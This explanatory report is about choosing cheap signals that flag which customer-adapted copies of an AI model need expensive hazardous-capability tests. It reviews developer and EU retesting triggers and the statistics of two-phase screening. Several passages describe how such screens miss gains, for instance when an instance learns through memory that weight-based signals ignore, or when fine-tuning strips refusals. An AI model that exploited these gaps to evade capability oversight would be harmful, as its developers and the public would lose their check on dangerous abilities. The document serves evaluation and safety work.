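# Choosing and validating cheap first-phase signals of capability gain in adapted AI models

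## What is a first-phase signal of capability gain, and why screen adapted models at all?

AI developers test their strongest models for hazardous capabilities, meaning abilities that could enable severe harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Those tests cover the model as released, but customers then change it by training it on their own documents or letting it keep notes from one task to the next. A changed copy may be able to do things that the original could not. A first-phase signal of capability gain is a cheap measurement that a provider takes on every changed copy to decide which copies need the expensive hazard tests.

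Suppose a provider hosts 10,000 copies of one model. The shared original is the base model, and each copy that a customer has changed is an adapted instance. The customers are tenants, meaning that the provider keeps their data and instances separate. One tenant is a law firm whose instance has trained on contracts. Another is a biotechnology company whose instance has worked through two years of laboratory protocols, and a third is a security firm that clients authorize to break into their networks. The provider can pay for about 300 full tests a year. If it chose instances at random, it would miss on average 97 of every 100 dangerous ones. A signal that costs a few dollars per instance could help the provider choose which to test, provided that the signal correlates with the full test's result. We don't yet know whether any cheap measurement does, and the answer probably differs between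 kinds of adaptation.

### How one model becomes thousands

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on examples that the customer picks. It used to require an infrastructure team, a supply of processors and a lot of debugging. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), the commercial training service Tinker has reduced that work to a few lines of code, with customers supplying their data and training loop and the service handling the infrastructure.

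Customers often fine-tune a model with a LoRA adapter, which Thinking Machines Lab describes in the *LoRA Primer* in Tinker's documentation. The adapter is a small set of weights (the numbers that training sets) added to the model. Fine-tuning trains these and leaves the original weights fixed. The base model multiplies its input by a grid of numbers W, and the adapted instance multiplies it by W + BA, where the grids B and A are very thin. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has a width ("rank") of 16, B and A together hold about 131,000 numbers, against 16.8 million in W. A provider can therefore store the base model once with thousands of adapters beside it, which lowers the cost of running a fleet of 10,000 instances but not the cost of testing them.

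Training can continue after a model is in use, as it does with Composer, the coding model made by the programming-tools company Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) from live sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor then runs the new version against its benchmarks and ships it, as often as every five hours. The benchmark run is meant to catch significant regressions, and an improvement at writing attack code would not count as one. Cursor is also exploring versions for particular organisations, which would mean many changing models instead of one. The company that adapts a model may also not be the one that first trained it. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese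 developer Moonshot.

The third route is lasting memory, which does not change the weights. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) explains how the company's model, Claude, decides what to remember from its work and later reorganises and corrects its notes in a process Anthropic calls dreaming. 杨 (2026) reports in the DoNews article *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* that the notes are kept in a separate store that later sessions read. Two instances with the same weights can therefore differ in what they can do, and a signal based only on weights would not detect the difference.

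### The full test and its price

The full test is the expensive evaluation of hazardous capability, in which evaluators try hard to draw out the model's best performance. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. Evaluators therefore have to establish what the model adds to the means a particular actor already has, as well as whether the model is clever.

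Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety document released with the model, draws on automated evaluations, attempts by outside experts to get dangerous help from the model, third-party assessments, and uplift trials, which compare people's performance on a task with and without the model. In one exercise, five PhD-level biologists were paired with specialists in using language models and given 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease. Reviewers at MCNAIR, who examined the public evidence, concluded that most of Anthropic's finding on novel chemical and biological weapons rests on human-intensive work of this kind. If they are right, a provider that runs only the automated evaluations has not done a full test.

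Uplift trials take the most time. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 novices work in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that model making a virus from its known genetic sequence. At Composer's fastest pace, about 270 new versions would appear in that time. Of the participants with access to language models, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, against 6.6 percent of those with only the internet, although models of that generation did very well on biology benchmarks. The trial is weak evidence about the stronger models of late 2026, but it shows why a benchmark score cannot simply replace an uplift trial. Some trials are shorter. According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan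 for acquiring a bioweapon, and had the consultancy Deloitte grade the plans.

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* puts the cost of a well-powered uplift study in the millions of dollars. Developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands, and running it on a new model costs a fraction of that, which can still be a large sum. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), one run of PaperBench, a benchmark in which a model must replicate twenty machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500, and eight runs for reliability cost more than $75,000. Running this one benchmark once on each of the 10,000 instances would cost $95 million and cover only one domain. Cyber tests cost less per attempt. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports an average of around $10 with a limit of 50 million tokens, but reliably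 estimating a model's best performance takes many tasks and several attempts at each.

Developers already skip some tests. Anthropic, for example, may leave out uplift trials for a model that does not advance the frontier, because it considers the result unlikely to change its assessment. People who know how the model was trained make that judgement, one model at a time. A provider with 10,000 instances and limited access to its tenants' data needs a rule it can apply automatically, but most of the retesting triggers that companies and lawmakers have written so far are blunt.

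### What counts as a gain

Capability gain is the rise in an instance's full-test score over that of its base model:

gain = full-test score of the instance − full-test score of the base model

Subtracting the base model's score from the adapted model's score measures capability gain only if both scores come from the same test under the same settings. When Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions that include images, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Their ranking reversed although neither model had changed, and Anthropic considers the differences meaningless. A provider that compared an instance's score from this month with the base model's score from last year could easily find an apparent gain of 0.03 in an unchanged model.

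A larger gain also does not always mean greater danger. Anthropic regards a score above 0.80 on its long virology tasks as notable. A model that climbs from 0.78 to 0.82 crosses that threshold with a gain of 0.04, while one that climbs from 0.30 to 0.60 gains far more but remains well below it. The provider has to decide before screening whether it is looking for gain or danger. The closer the base model already is to the threshold, the smaller the gains a useful signal must detect.

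A signal can change for several reasons, and some of them are not capability gains. The simplest is new ability, as when the biotechnology company's instance has learned from unpublished protocols how to fix a step that the base model gets wrong on every attempt.

Capability gain also includes ability that the base model already had but that adaptation has made easier to draw out. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* points out that a model may have a capability but show it inconsistently, in which case the barrier for an attacker is the cost of making enough attempts. Suppose each attempt at an intrusion costs $10. If the base model succeeds once in 200 attempts, a success costs $2,000 on average; if the adapted model succeeds once in ten, it costs $100. That difference matters to a criminal with many targets and little money. It is hard to separate this kind of gain from new ability,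 because the distinction depends on how large a budget the full test allowed. AISI notes that a capped token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, so a failure may only mean that the budget ran out. A test with a larger budget might have found the ability in the base model and recorded a smaller gain, or none.

Adaptation can also raise a model's test score without adding capability, by weakening the training that makes it decline dangerous requests. Suppose a base model scores 0.10 on a weapons test because it refuses most of the questions, and a fine-tuned instance answers them all and scores 0.50. The apparent gain is 0.40, but if the base model would also score 0.50 without its refusals, the true gain is zero. To avoid this error, Anthropic runs the tests that are prone to refusals on a "helpful-only" version of the model, with the harmlessness safeguards removed, though even that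 version occasionally refused. A provider needs the same kind of baseline for its fleet.

A model's knowledge and its tendency to refuse can be only loosely related. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological topics, scoring what each model knew, how well it resisted persistent manipulation, and how usable its answers were once it gave in. The correlations between the three scores lay between 0.33 and 0.56, and models with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted. Twelve is a small sample, and these were separate commercial models, whereas a provider would be comparing adapted instances of a single base. Still, the result is a reason not to read a drop in refusals as a rise in skill. An instance that has lost its refusals may well be dangerous, since the next user no longer has to work for an answer. But the provider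 can detect that loss with a refusal test and repair it with safeguards, without using one of its 300 full tests.

### Cheap first, expensive second

A two-phase screen measures every instance cheaply, then runs the full tests only on the instances that the first measurement flags. Evaluators already work this way for ordinary abilities. Flash-HELM, a procedure that Hugging Face describes, runs cheap evaluations on all models and reserves the detailed ones for the top candidates. SecureBio proposes a similar approach for biological risk. It would look for "correlates of uplift", benchmark results that move with the outcomes of laboratory trials, so that a few trials can anchor a much larger and cheaper monitoring programme. Few studies have tried such a screen on hazardous capability in adapted instances, so much of the evidence has to come from related problems.

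Suppose a provider runs both the signal and the full test on 20 instances to learn how well the signal works. These 20 instances are the validation sample. The full test finds that four are hazardous and sixteen are harmless. The provider sets a threshold on the signal, and the two together form a screen, which flags every instance above the threshold as needing the full test. The screen flags three of the four hazardous instances, so its sensitivity, the share of hazardous instances it flags, is 75 percent. It leaves fourteen of the sixteen harmless instances unflagged, so its specificity is 87.5 percent. A lower threshold might catch the fourth hazardous instance but produce more false alarms. SecureBio argues that in biology a missed danger is far worse than a false alarm, which favours a low threshold for as long as the budget lasts.

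The AUC is the chance that the signal ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Four hazardous and sixteen harmless instances make 64 pairs; if the hazardous instance has the higher signal in 56 of them, the AUC is 56/64, or 0.875. The screen–test correlation measures how closely the signal and the full-test result move together across instances. If three instances have signals of 1, 2 and 3 and gains of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, the correlation is 1; if the signal is unrelated to the gains, it will be near 0. A signal can correlate well overall because it ranks the harmless majority accurately, and still miss the one hazardous instance. Any of these figures can also become outdated, because a signal can lose predictive value as models, users or adaptation methods change. This is called signal decay.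 For example, a threshold that worked while tenants were fine-tuning may fail once they switch to memory.

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text. The same question about a virus produces somewhat different activations in the base model and in an instance that has trained on virology. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. An engineer might record the activations for a thousand exam questions, note which questions the model went on to answer correctly, and train a probe to predict from the activations alone whether the model will answer a new question correctly.

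The candidates for a first-phase signal fall into five families:

- The amount of adaptation is a count of what went in, such as training examples, training steps or stored notes.
- The changed weights allow a comparison between the instance and its base model before anyone runs either of them.
- Internal activations, usually read through a probe, may reveal knowledge or skill that the instance's answers do not.
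- Usage records contain what users ask for and what the instance does in response, so far as the tenant's privacy allows the provider to look.
- Short benchmarks put a small set of questions or tasks to the instance in place of the full test.

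## Which cheap triggers for retesting do developers and regulators already use?

AI companies and regulators already decide when to repeat a model's full tests by looking at how much computation went into the model, how long ago its developer last tested it, or how it scores on automated benchmarks. Most of these rules suit a company that releases a few large models a year. A provider with 10,000 adapted instances would also want to know whether a single tenant's copy can trigger a rule, and whether published evidence shows that the rule tracks the results of the full tests.

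### Anthropic's two triggers of 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained a two-phase screen for the company's own models. The first phase, a "preliminary assessment", took less work and compared the model with the last one that had gone through the second phase, a "comprehensive assessment". The comprehensive assessment was meant to determine whether a model was unlikely to reach any of Anthropic's capability thresholds, such as the ability to significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use biological weapons.

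Anthropic would run the comprehensive assessment if the model was "notably more capable" than that predecessor. This meant that either its scores on automated tests in risky domains had risen by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in "effective compute", or six months of fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out capability had accumulated. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, chose to order the assessment.

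Compute is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, counted in FLOP. A model can improve because its developer spends more compute or because the developer has found better training methods, and effective compute puts both on one scale. The developer first measures how test scores rise as compute increases. Suppose the last fully tested model scores 40 points, and each doubling of its training compute would add 5 points. A new model with score S then has this much effective compute relative to the old one:

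K = 2^((S − 40)/5)

A model that scores 50 has K = 2² = 4 and gets the comprehensive assessment, even if better methods let the developer reach that score with only twice the compute.

Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, the long first stage of training, on a weighted mix of datasets in fields such as coding and science. Averaging over a mix hides narrow gains. If the biotechnology company's instance gains 20 points on virology and nothing elsewhere, and virology makes up a tenth of the mix, the average rises by 2 points. K is then 2^0.4, or about 1.3, far below the fourfold trigger. A provider could avoid this by scoring each hazardous domain separately on every instance, but that would mean running a short benchmark, and the provider would need to know how well it predicts the full test. Anthropic called measuring effective compute an open research question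 and said it might replace the metric. The policy includes no figures on how often a model below the fourfold trigger would have failed a comprehensive assessment.

The six-month trigger was cruder, as Anthropic admitted. The company used calendar time because it did not yet have a metric for the effect of fine-tuning, better prompting and better agent software. A provider of adapted instances faces a similar problem. In the change log to its policy, Anthropic (2026) records that an earlier version required tests every three months and that the company once finished three days late. It extended the interval to six months so that its teams would not rush drawing out the models' best performance, not because it had measured how fast the models improved.

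A calendar doesn't help choose which instances in a fleet to test. All 10,000 would come due twice a year, requiring 20,000 full tests against a budget of 300. A calendar would also be slow for a model that keeps training. At the fastest pace of Cursor's Composer, about 870 versions would ship between tests.

Anthropic also dealt with customers' fine-tuning by leaving headroom. When it tested a model, it allowed for the possibility that someone would later modify the model through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products, or steal it, and push it over a threshold. If a base model scores 0.60, the threshold is 0.80 and no plausible fine-tuning adds more than 0.10, one test covers every descendant and the provider needs no screen. At a base score of 0.75, one test is not enough, because fine-tuning could push a descendant over the threshold. This approach depends on the estimate of 0.10, and Anthropic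 wrote that such effects were very difficult to estimate given the state of research. Its earlier policy had raised a similar problem. That policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer" between tests, but according to the Anthropic change log, the company's evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish it. Anthropic could not confidently predict the buffer with its techniques, so it relied on observation and rough forecasts.

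The 2025 policy also used an easier task as a proxy for a harder one. To rule out that a model could automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, Anthropic considered it enough to show that the model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. A model that fails the easier test is unlikely to pass the harder one, so a provider could test for hazards in the same way. For example, an instance that cannot plan a routine laboratory procedure probably cannot plan a dangerous one. The proxy stops working once the base model passes it, because every instance then passes too. By February 2026 Anthropic was reporting that it had become increasingly difficult to rule out the researcher threshold with confidence, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like.

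### From a number to a judgement

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, no longer has the fourfold trigger or the six-month one. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models and on internal models that pose significantly greater risks than the models it has already covered. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than the models already analysed, it has 30 days from that conclusion to publish an analysis.

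Anthropic gives no number for "significantly". It argues that AI is changing too fast for it to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. People using judgement can also consider evidence that a fixed metric would miss. But a provider with many models can't automate that judgement, and outsiders can't count the trigger's hits and misses without a stated cut-off.

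Because the trigger compares a model with all previously analysed models, it can also miss a large gain in an older one. Suppose Anthropic's newest model scores 0.85 on a hazard test and the company has published an analysis of it. A customer then fine-tunes an older model, raising its score from 0.50 to 0.82. The fine-tuned instance has passed a danger line of 0.80, but it is still weaker than the newest model, so it would not trigger its own analysis. That may be reasonable if the older model has the same safeguards as the newest. Otherwise, the trigger misses an instance that has crossed the danger line without those safeguards. Anthropic also expects to analyse similar models as a group and to justify the grouping. Thousands of instances of one base model would be an obvious group, but Anthropic would have to show that none of them had diverged from the rest.

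### Trigger points in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it classes as having "systemic risk". Providers can meet those duties by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code on severe harms, including biological weapons and cyberattacks.

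Under Measure 1.2 of the Code, a company screens its model for as long as it is in use, running "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points it chooses. It can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute (the computation used to answer) or affordances (the model's tools and permissions). It uses the results, along with monitoring and incident reports, to decide whether to test more widely or repeat the full risk assessment. The full assessment has much stricter standards for its tests, including state-of-the-art efforts to draw out capability. The Code gives 20 working days as an appropriate minimum for most of these tests, which would come to 200,000 working days for 10,000 instances.

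Because companies choose their own trigger points, a provider could set one for individual instances. For example, it could run a short cyber benchmark whenever a tenant's training data passes ten million tokens or an instance gains permission to execute code. The Code does not require this. It treats versions fine-tuned for different purposes as the same model, and under it companies should consider all the versions that together create the risk. It specifically lists the most advanced versions, those same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. A biotechnology company's private instance is not in wide use, and the provider won't know whether it is among the most advanced until it has measured it.

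Companies must describe and justify their trigger points in a safety framework. They give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy, but have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The regulator could therefore see evidence that a trigger predicts the result of a full assessment, while researchers and other providers do not.

Measure 7.6 is the broadest rule in the Code. Before releasing a model, a company sends the AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable. It must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. Examples include a material change in capability through further training, new tools or more inference compute. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new report and the full assessment behind it before releasing the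 changed model. For its most capable models, it also sends an update every six months, unless nothing has changed, a stronger model is due within a month, or the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer".

As worded, Measure 7.6 would cover a tenant's instance that had learned to design pathogens. But the duty begins when the company has grounds to believe that capability has changed. A first-phase signal could provide those grounds for a fleet of private instances, though a company that measured nothing would take longer to acquire any.

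The category of "similarly safe or safer" models comes closest to a formal rule for using light-weight benchmarks on derived models. A company picks a reference model and runs these benchmarks on both it and the new model, covering general ability and the specific hazard. The new model qualifies if it scores no higher than the reference on any of them, within a negligible margin of error. The company must also foresee no materially different route to harm and know of no difference that would materially increase the risk. It can then skip some duties, such as hiring independent evaluators. If the reference later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

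This screen has two weaknesses. First, the reference model may not have had a full assessment, because the Code also accepts a model that was on the market before the Code was published, if the company knows it well and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. Second, the Code requires a safety margin for measurement error but doesn't specify its size, and it gives no evidence on how often a model with matching benchmark scores turns out to be more dangerous than its reference. The size matters because a very wide margin would rule out even an unchanged copy of the reference model, and a very narrow one would let small gains through.

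### A third of the original training compute

A different rule applies when another company modifies the model. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act, the modifier counts as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

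The Commission made the threshold relative so that it would treat large and small models alike. Training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters (the model's weights), N, multiplied by the amount of training data, D. If the modifier trains the same model further, N is the same before and after and cancels out:

modification compute / original compute ≈ (N × D_new) / (N × D_original) = D_new / D_original

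The rule therefore applies roughly when the new training data exceed a third of the original data. If a base model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier would have to train it on about 5 trillion more for the rule to apply. If the biotechnology company fine-tunes its instance on 50 million tokens of laboratory protocols, it uses a hundred-thousandth of those 5 trillion tokens. An instance that only accumulates notes in a memory store uses no training compute at all.

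The Commission expects few current modifications to meet the criterion, describes it as primarily forward-looking, and elsewhere in the guidelines calls training compute an imperfect proxy for capability. Its *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances and that the high threshold is meant to spare most companies that build on existing models. The guidelines are not legally binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The criterion may work well enough for dividing legal duties between companies, but as a signal of hazardous capability it would have a sensitivity close to zero in a fleet of ordinary fine-tuned instances, since almost none of them would meet the threshold whatever they had learned. The section on fine-tuning volume takes up the empirical question of whether smaller amounts of fine-tuning carry any useful information.

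The one-third rule may not apply to instances that a provider hosts. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, the European Commission says that authorities must decide case by case who modified it, and that control over the weights may be an important factor. The host usually has that control. If the host is also the original developer and counts as the modifier, the adapted instances are part of its existing model's lifecycle, regardless of how much compute the fine-tuning used, and its duty to assess systemic risk continues throughout. The one-third threshold then does not apply, so the developer again needs its own way to find the instances that have changed.

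### Substantial modification

The AI Act's older test for changed products applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in sensitive areas of public life, not to general-purpose models. Under Article 3(23), a change made after release is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of someone repurposing a system designed for an ordinary use for a high-risk area.

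A test of purpose can detect when a customer moves a model into a new line of work, but not when the model becomes much better at its existing work. The biotechnology company's instance, for example, has done laboratory work throughout its two years of use. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an external study for the Commission's research centre, point out that the test doesn't transfer directly to general-purpose models, which have no single intended purpose. A test of compliance doesn't help much either, because it assumes that someone already knows whether the changed model still meets the rules.

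Under the same Act, changes to a system that continues to learn after release do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the start. A provider of adapted instances could in theory do the same by proving a limit on how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues knew of no technique that could prove such a limit and doubted that one would appear soon, since the effect of training on new data is hard to predict before anyone has seen the data.

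They propose measuring the change instead. The direct method is to test the original and modified models extensively, then compare their capability profiles or their answers to individual questions. A method that takes less work is to predict the result of that comparison from proxies taken from the modification itself, such as the type of fine-tuning, the compute and the amount of data. They leave the threshold to policymakers and call for experiments to establish whether the proxies predict behavioural change. The Commission's guidelines base the one-third rule on an "expectation" that a modification of that size will produce a significant change. The proposed experiments could replace that expectation with a measured error rate, though for hazardous capability the direct comparison would have to include the full test.

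## How accurate must a cheap signal be, alone or combined with others?

How accurate a signal must be depends on what the provider uses it for. The provider may want to estimate how much the fleet has gained overall, or how common hazardous instances are, for example to decide whether a fine-tuning service needs stronger safeguards. Even a weak signal can improve these estimates, because the provider can measure its errors on a few instances and correct for them across the fleet. If the provider instead wants to find and restrict each hazardous instance, that correction doesn't help, because a hazardous instance with a low signal stays in use even when the fleet-wide estimate is accurate.

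### Estimating the fleet's average

Survey statisticians have also faced the estimation problem. In 1937, Milton Friedman and Sidney Wilcox asked the statistician Jerzy Neyman how to survey family spending when a long interview about purchases is expensive and a question about income is cheap. Neyman published his answer, a method he called double sampling, in 1938 and reprinted it in *Lectures and Conferences on Mathematical Statistics and Probability* (Neyman, 1952).

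A provider using Neyman's method would measure the signal on a large random sample of instances and group the instances into bands by signal value. It would then run the full test on a few random instances from each band, average each band's scores, and weight each average by the band's share of the large sample. Larger bands, and bands whose full-test scores vary more, get more of the tests. The bands must differ in their full-test scores, but the signal doesn't have to equal those scores.

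Neyman's worked examples show that double sampling can be less accurate than spending the whole budget on full measurements. In one, a full measurement cost four times as much as a cheap one, and double sampling gave a variance (the expected squared error of the estimate) about 6 percent higher. When he raised the cost ratio to 40 and left the population unchanged, using only full measurements gave a variance 46 percent higher than double sampling. With the ratio back at four but the bands' averages further apart, double sampling did better by about 15 percent.

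The bands can be fairly coarse. Kono (1950), in *Note on the double sampling method*, calculated that eight equal-sized bands retain about 96 percent of the variance that the signal explains, if the two measurements are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve and they are linearly related).

A provider can also use the signal's exact value. Cochran, in *Sampling Techniques*, a standard textbook, treats double sampling at chapter length, and Ahmed and Bonham, in *Optimum Allocation in Multivariate Double Sampling for Biomass Estimation*, set out his regression estimator:

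estimated mean = ȳ + b(x̄′ − x̄)

Here ȳ and x̄ are the average full-test score and average signal among the n instances that got both measurements, x̄′ is the average signal among all n′ screened instances, and b is the slope of the line that best predicts the score from the signal. If the fully tested instances happen to have higher signals than the rest, the second term lowers the estimate to compensate. The variance is approximately

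V = S²(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²S²/n′

where S² is the variance of full-test scores across the fleet and ρ is the screen–test correlation. The signal explains a share ρ² of the variation in scores, and the provider learns about that share from the large sample. Only the full tests give information about the rest.

To find out when this beats spending everything on full tests, let a full test cost c_f and a signal c_s, with a budget C = n·c_f + n′·c_s. Splitting the budget in the best way gives

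V = S²(√(c_f(1 − ρ²)) + ρ√c_s)²/C

Full tests alone give S²c_f/C. Double sampling is therefore better when

√(1 − ρ²) + ρ√(c_s/c_f) < 1

which rearranges to

c_f/c_s > (1 + √(1 − ρ²))²/ρ²

The full test must cost more than 4 times as much as the signal at a correlation of ρ = 0.8, about 14 times as much at 0.5, and about 42 times as much at 0.3. Murakami (1950) derived the same condition in *Some considerations on the ratio and regression estimates*, expressed as a minimum correlation for a given cost ratio.

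Ahmed and Bonham applied the method to grassland, where clipping and weighing the plants on a plot took ten times as long as judging their weight by eye. They wanted to estimate the weight of each of several species to a set precision, and the plan that took the least work was to clip 99 plots and judge 672 by eye. A provider that tracks virology, cyberattacks and other hazards would face a similar problem, since one set of tests has to be precise enough for every hazard.

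Suppose that a full test costs $20,000 and a signal $10. At that ratio of 2,000, even a signal with a correlation of 0.05 would meet the cost condition and be worth its price, but it would reduce the variance by almost nothing. The size of the reduction depends on ρ². If the provider screens the whole fleet, it knows the fleet's average signal exactly, so the second term of the variance disappears, as the finite-population formula in the textbook chapter *Two-phase random sampling* shows. With ρ = 0.8, 300 full tests would then estimate the average gain as precisely as about 790 would without a signal. With ρ = 0.5, they would be equivalent to only about 400.

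The same mathematics has reached AI evaluation. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, combined a cheap "weak rater", such as a model that grades answers, with an expensive "strong rater", such as a human expert. If M is the weak rater's mean squared error, the best share of items to send to the strong rater is

√((c_s/c_f) × M/(S² − M))

With a cost ratio of 100 and M at 36 percent of S², the strong rater should rate 7.5 percent of the items. Once M comes close to S², it should rate all of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues also derived a rule that sends more items to the strong rater where the weak one is likely to be wrong, which helps most when some items are much harder than others. Their items were model outputs, but a provider could likewise run more full tests on the kinds of adaptation that its signal measures badly. The best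 rates depend on error sizes that nobody knows in advance. Neyman faced the same problem in 1938 and recommended a small preliminary study using both measurements. For a provider, that study would be the validation sample.

### Twenty hazardous instances in 10,000

Hazardous instances may be rare, and that makes both aims harder. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 instances are hazardous and the screen has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent:

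- Hazardous and flagged: 0.90 × 20 = 18
- Hazardous and missed: 2
- Harmless and flagged: 0.05 × 9,980 = 499
- Flagged in total: 517

About one flagged instance in 29 is hazardous, compared with one in 500 across the fleet. The provider can pay for only 300 full tests. If it tests flagged instances chosen at random, it will find about 10 of the 20 hazardous ones, whereas testing random instances from the fleet would find 0.6 on average. Almost all the flags are false alarms, so to test every flagged instance without lowering the signal's sensitivity, the provider would need a specificity of about 97.2 percent.

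The flags are also a poor count of the hazard. A provider that took them at face value would report 517 hazardous instances instead of 20. If it knows the screen's error rates, it can correct the number:

hazardous share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate)/(sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

This gives (0.0517 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.002, or 20 instances. But a small error in the assumed specificity can change the estimate greatly. If the true specificity is 94 percent and the provider believes it is 95, the screen will flag about 617 instances and the corrected estimate will be about 137 hazardous instances instead of 20.

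The provider can avoid this problem by fully testing a random sample of each group, because it doesn't have to assume the error rates. Without the screen, 300 random full tests would estimate the number of hazardous instances with a standard error (the typical size of the error) of about 25, and more than half the time they would find none. The provider could halve the standard error to about 13 by dividing the tests as Neyman recommends, with about 122 on flagged instances and 178 on the others, though that is still large for a true count of 20.

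Medical statisticians have compared such designs for measuring how common a disease is. *The Cost-Effectiveness of Reclassification Sampling for Prevalence Estimation* (Bekmetjev, VanBruggen and colleagues, 2012) calculates that a cheap test with 80 percent sensitivity and specificity is not worth adding when the perfect test costs only five times as much and at least a tenth of the population has the disease. A provider's full test will usually cost far more than five times as much as the cheap signal, so price is unlikely to rule out using the signal.

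### Why a correlation can mislead about the tail

Correlation is measured across the whole fleet, but the provider is looking for the top 0.2 percent. If the signal and the full-test score are jointly normal, the correlation determines how many of the top instances a screen will catch. Taylor and Russell developed this kind of calculation in 1939 to predict what share of the job applicants chosen by a test would succeed. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension* sets out their formula, which divides the share of people above both the test cut-off and the success cut-off by the share above the test cut-off. To calculate sensitivity, the provider instead divides by the share of instances above the hazard cut-off.

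The table applies the normal model to the fleet of 10,000 with 20 hazardous instances.

| Correlation | Cost ratio above which double sampling pays | Precision of 300 full tests with the fleet screened, in random full tests | Hazardous instances caught by flagging the top 5% | Caught by flagging the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 42 | 330 | 23% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 14 | 400 | 47% | 37% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 790 | 92% | 85% |

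The budget of 300 tests covers the top 3 percent. At a correlation of 0.8, the provider would find about 17 of the 20 hazardous instances, and at 0.5 only about 7. A correlation of 0.5 would be considered good in many studies and easily meets the cost condition for estimation, but it would leave most of the hazardous instances untested.

An instance's expected signal is closer to the average than its full-test score is. An instance at the hazard cut-off scores 2.88 standard deviations above the fleet's average. At ρ = 0.5, its expected signal is half of that, or 1.44. The threshold for flagging the top 5 percent is 1.64, so the instance will usually fall below it. At ρ = 0.8, its expected signal is 2.30, which is above the threshold. The essay *Why the tails come apart* discusses the same effect in everyday predictors, such as height in basketball.

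The normal model may also overstate how well the screen works. Suppose the signal equals the gain exactly in all 9,980 harmless instances. The 20 hazardous ones acquired their ability in a way the signal doesn't register, so their gains are five standard deviations above average but their signals are average. The correlation across the fleet is still about 0.98, yet the screen catches none of the hazardous instances. This could happen if the signal measured changes to the weights and the hazardous instances had learned through memory.

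A low correlation can be equally misleading. The screen with 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity has a correlation of only 0.17 between being flagged and being hazardous, because so few of the flagged instances are hazardous. The screen would still make the search far more efficient. A provider that wants to catch hazardous instances should therefore judge a signal by its sensitivity at the number of flags the provider can follow up. The provider has to estimate that sensitivity from hazardous instances in a validation sample.

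### Setting the threshold

The threshold should depend on what a miss costs. Let T be the price of a full test and L the harm that the provider expects to avoid by finding a hazardous instance. If p is the probability that an instance with a given signal is hazardous, testing it is worthwhile when

p × L > T, or p > T/L

With T at $20,000 and L at $1 million, the provider should test every instance whose probability of being hazardous exceeds 2 percent. With L at $10 million, the threshold falls to 0.2 percent, which is the fleet's average, so the provider would test every instance with above-average risk. L could be far higher for a biological weapon, in which case the provider should test the entire fleet, at a cost of $200 million.

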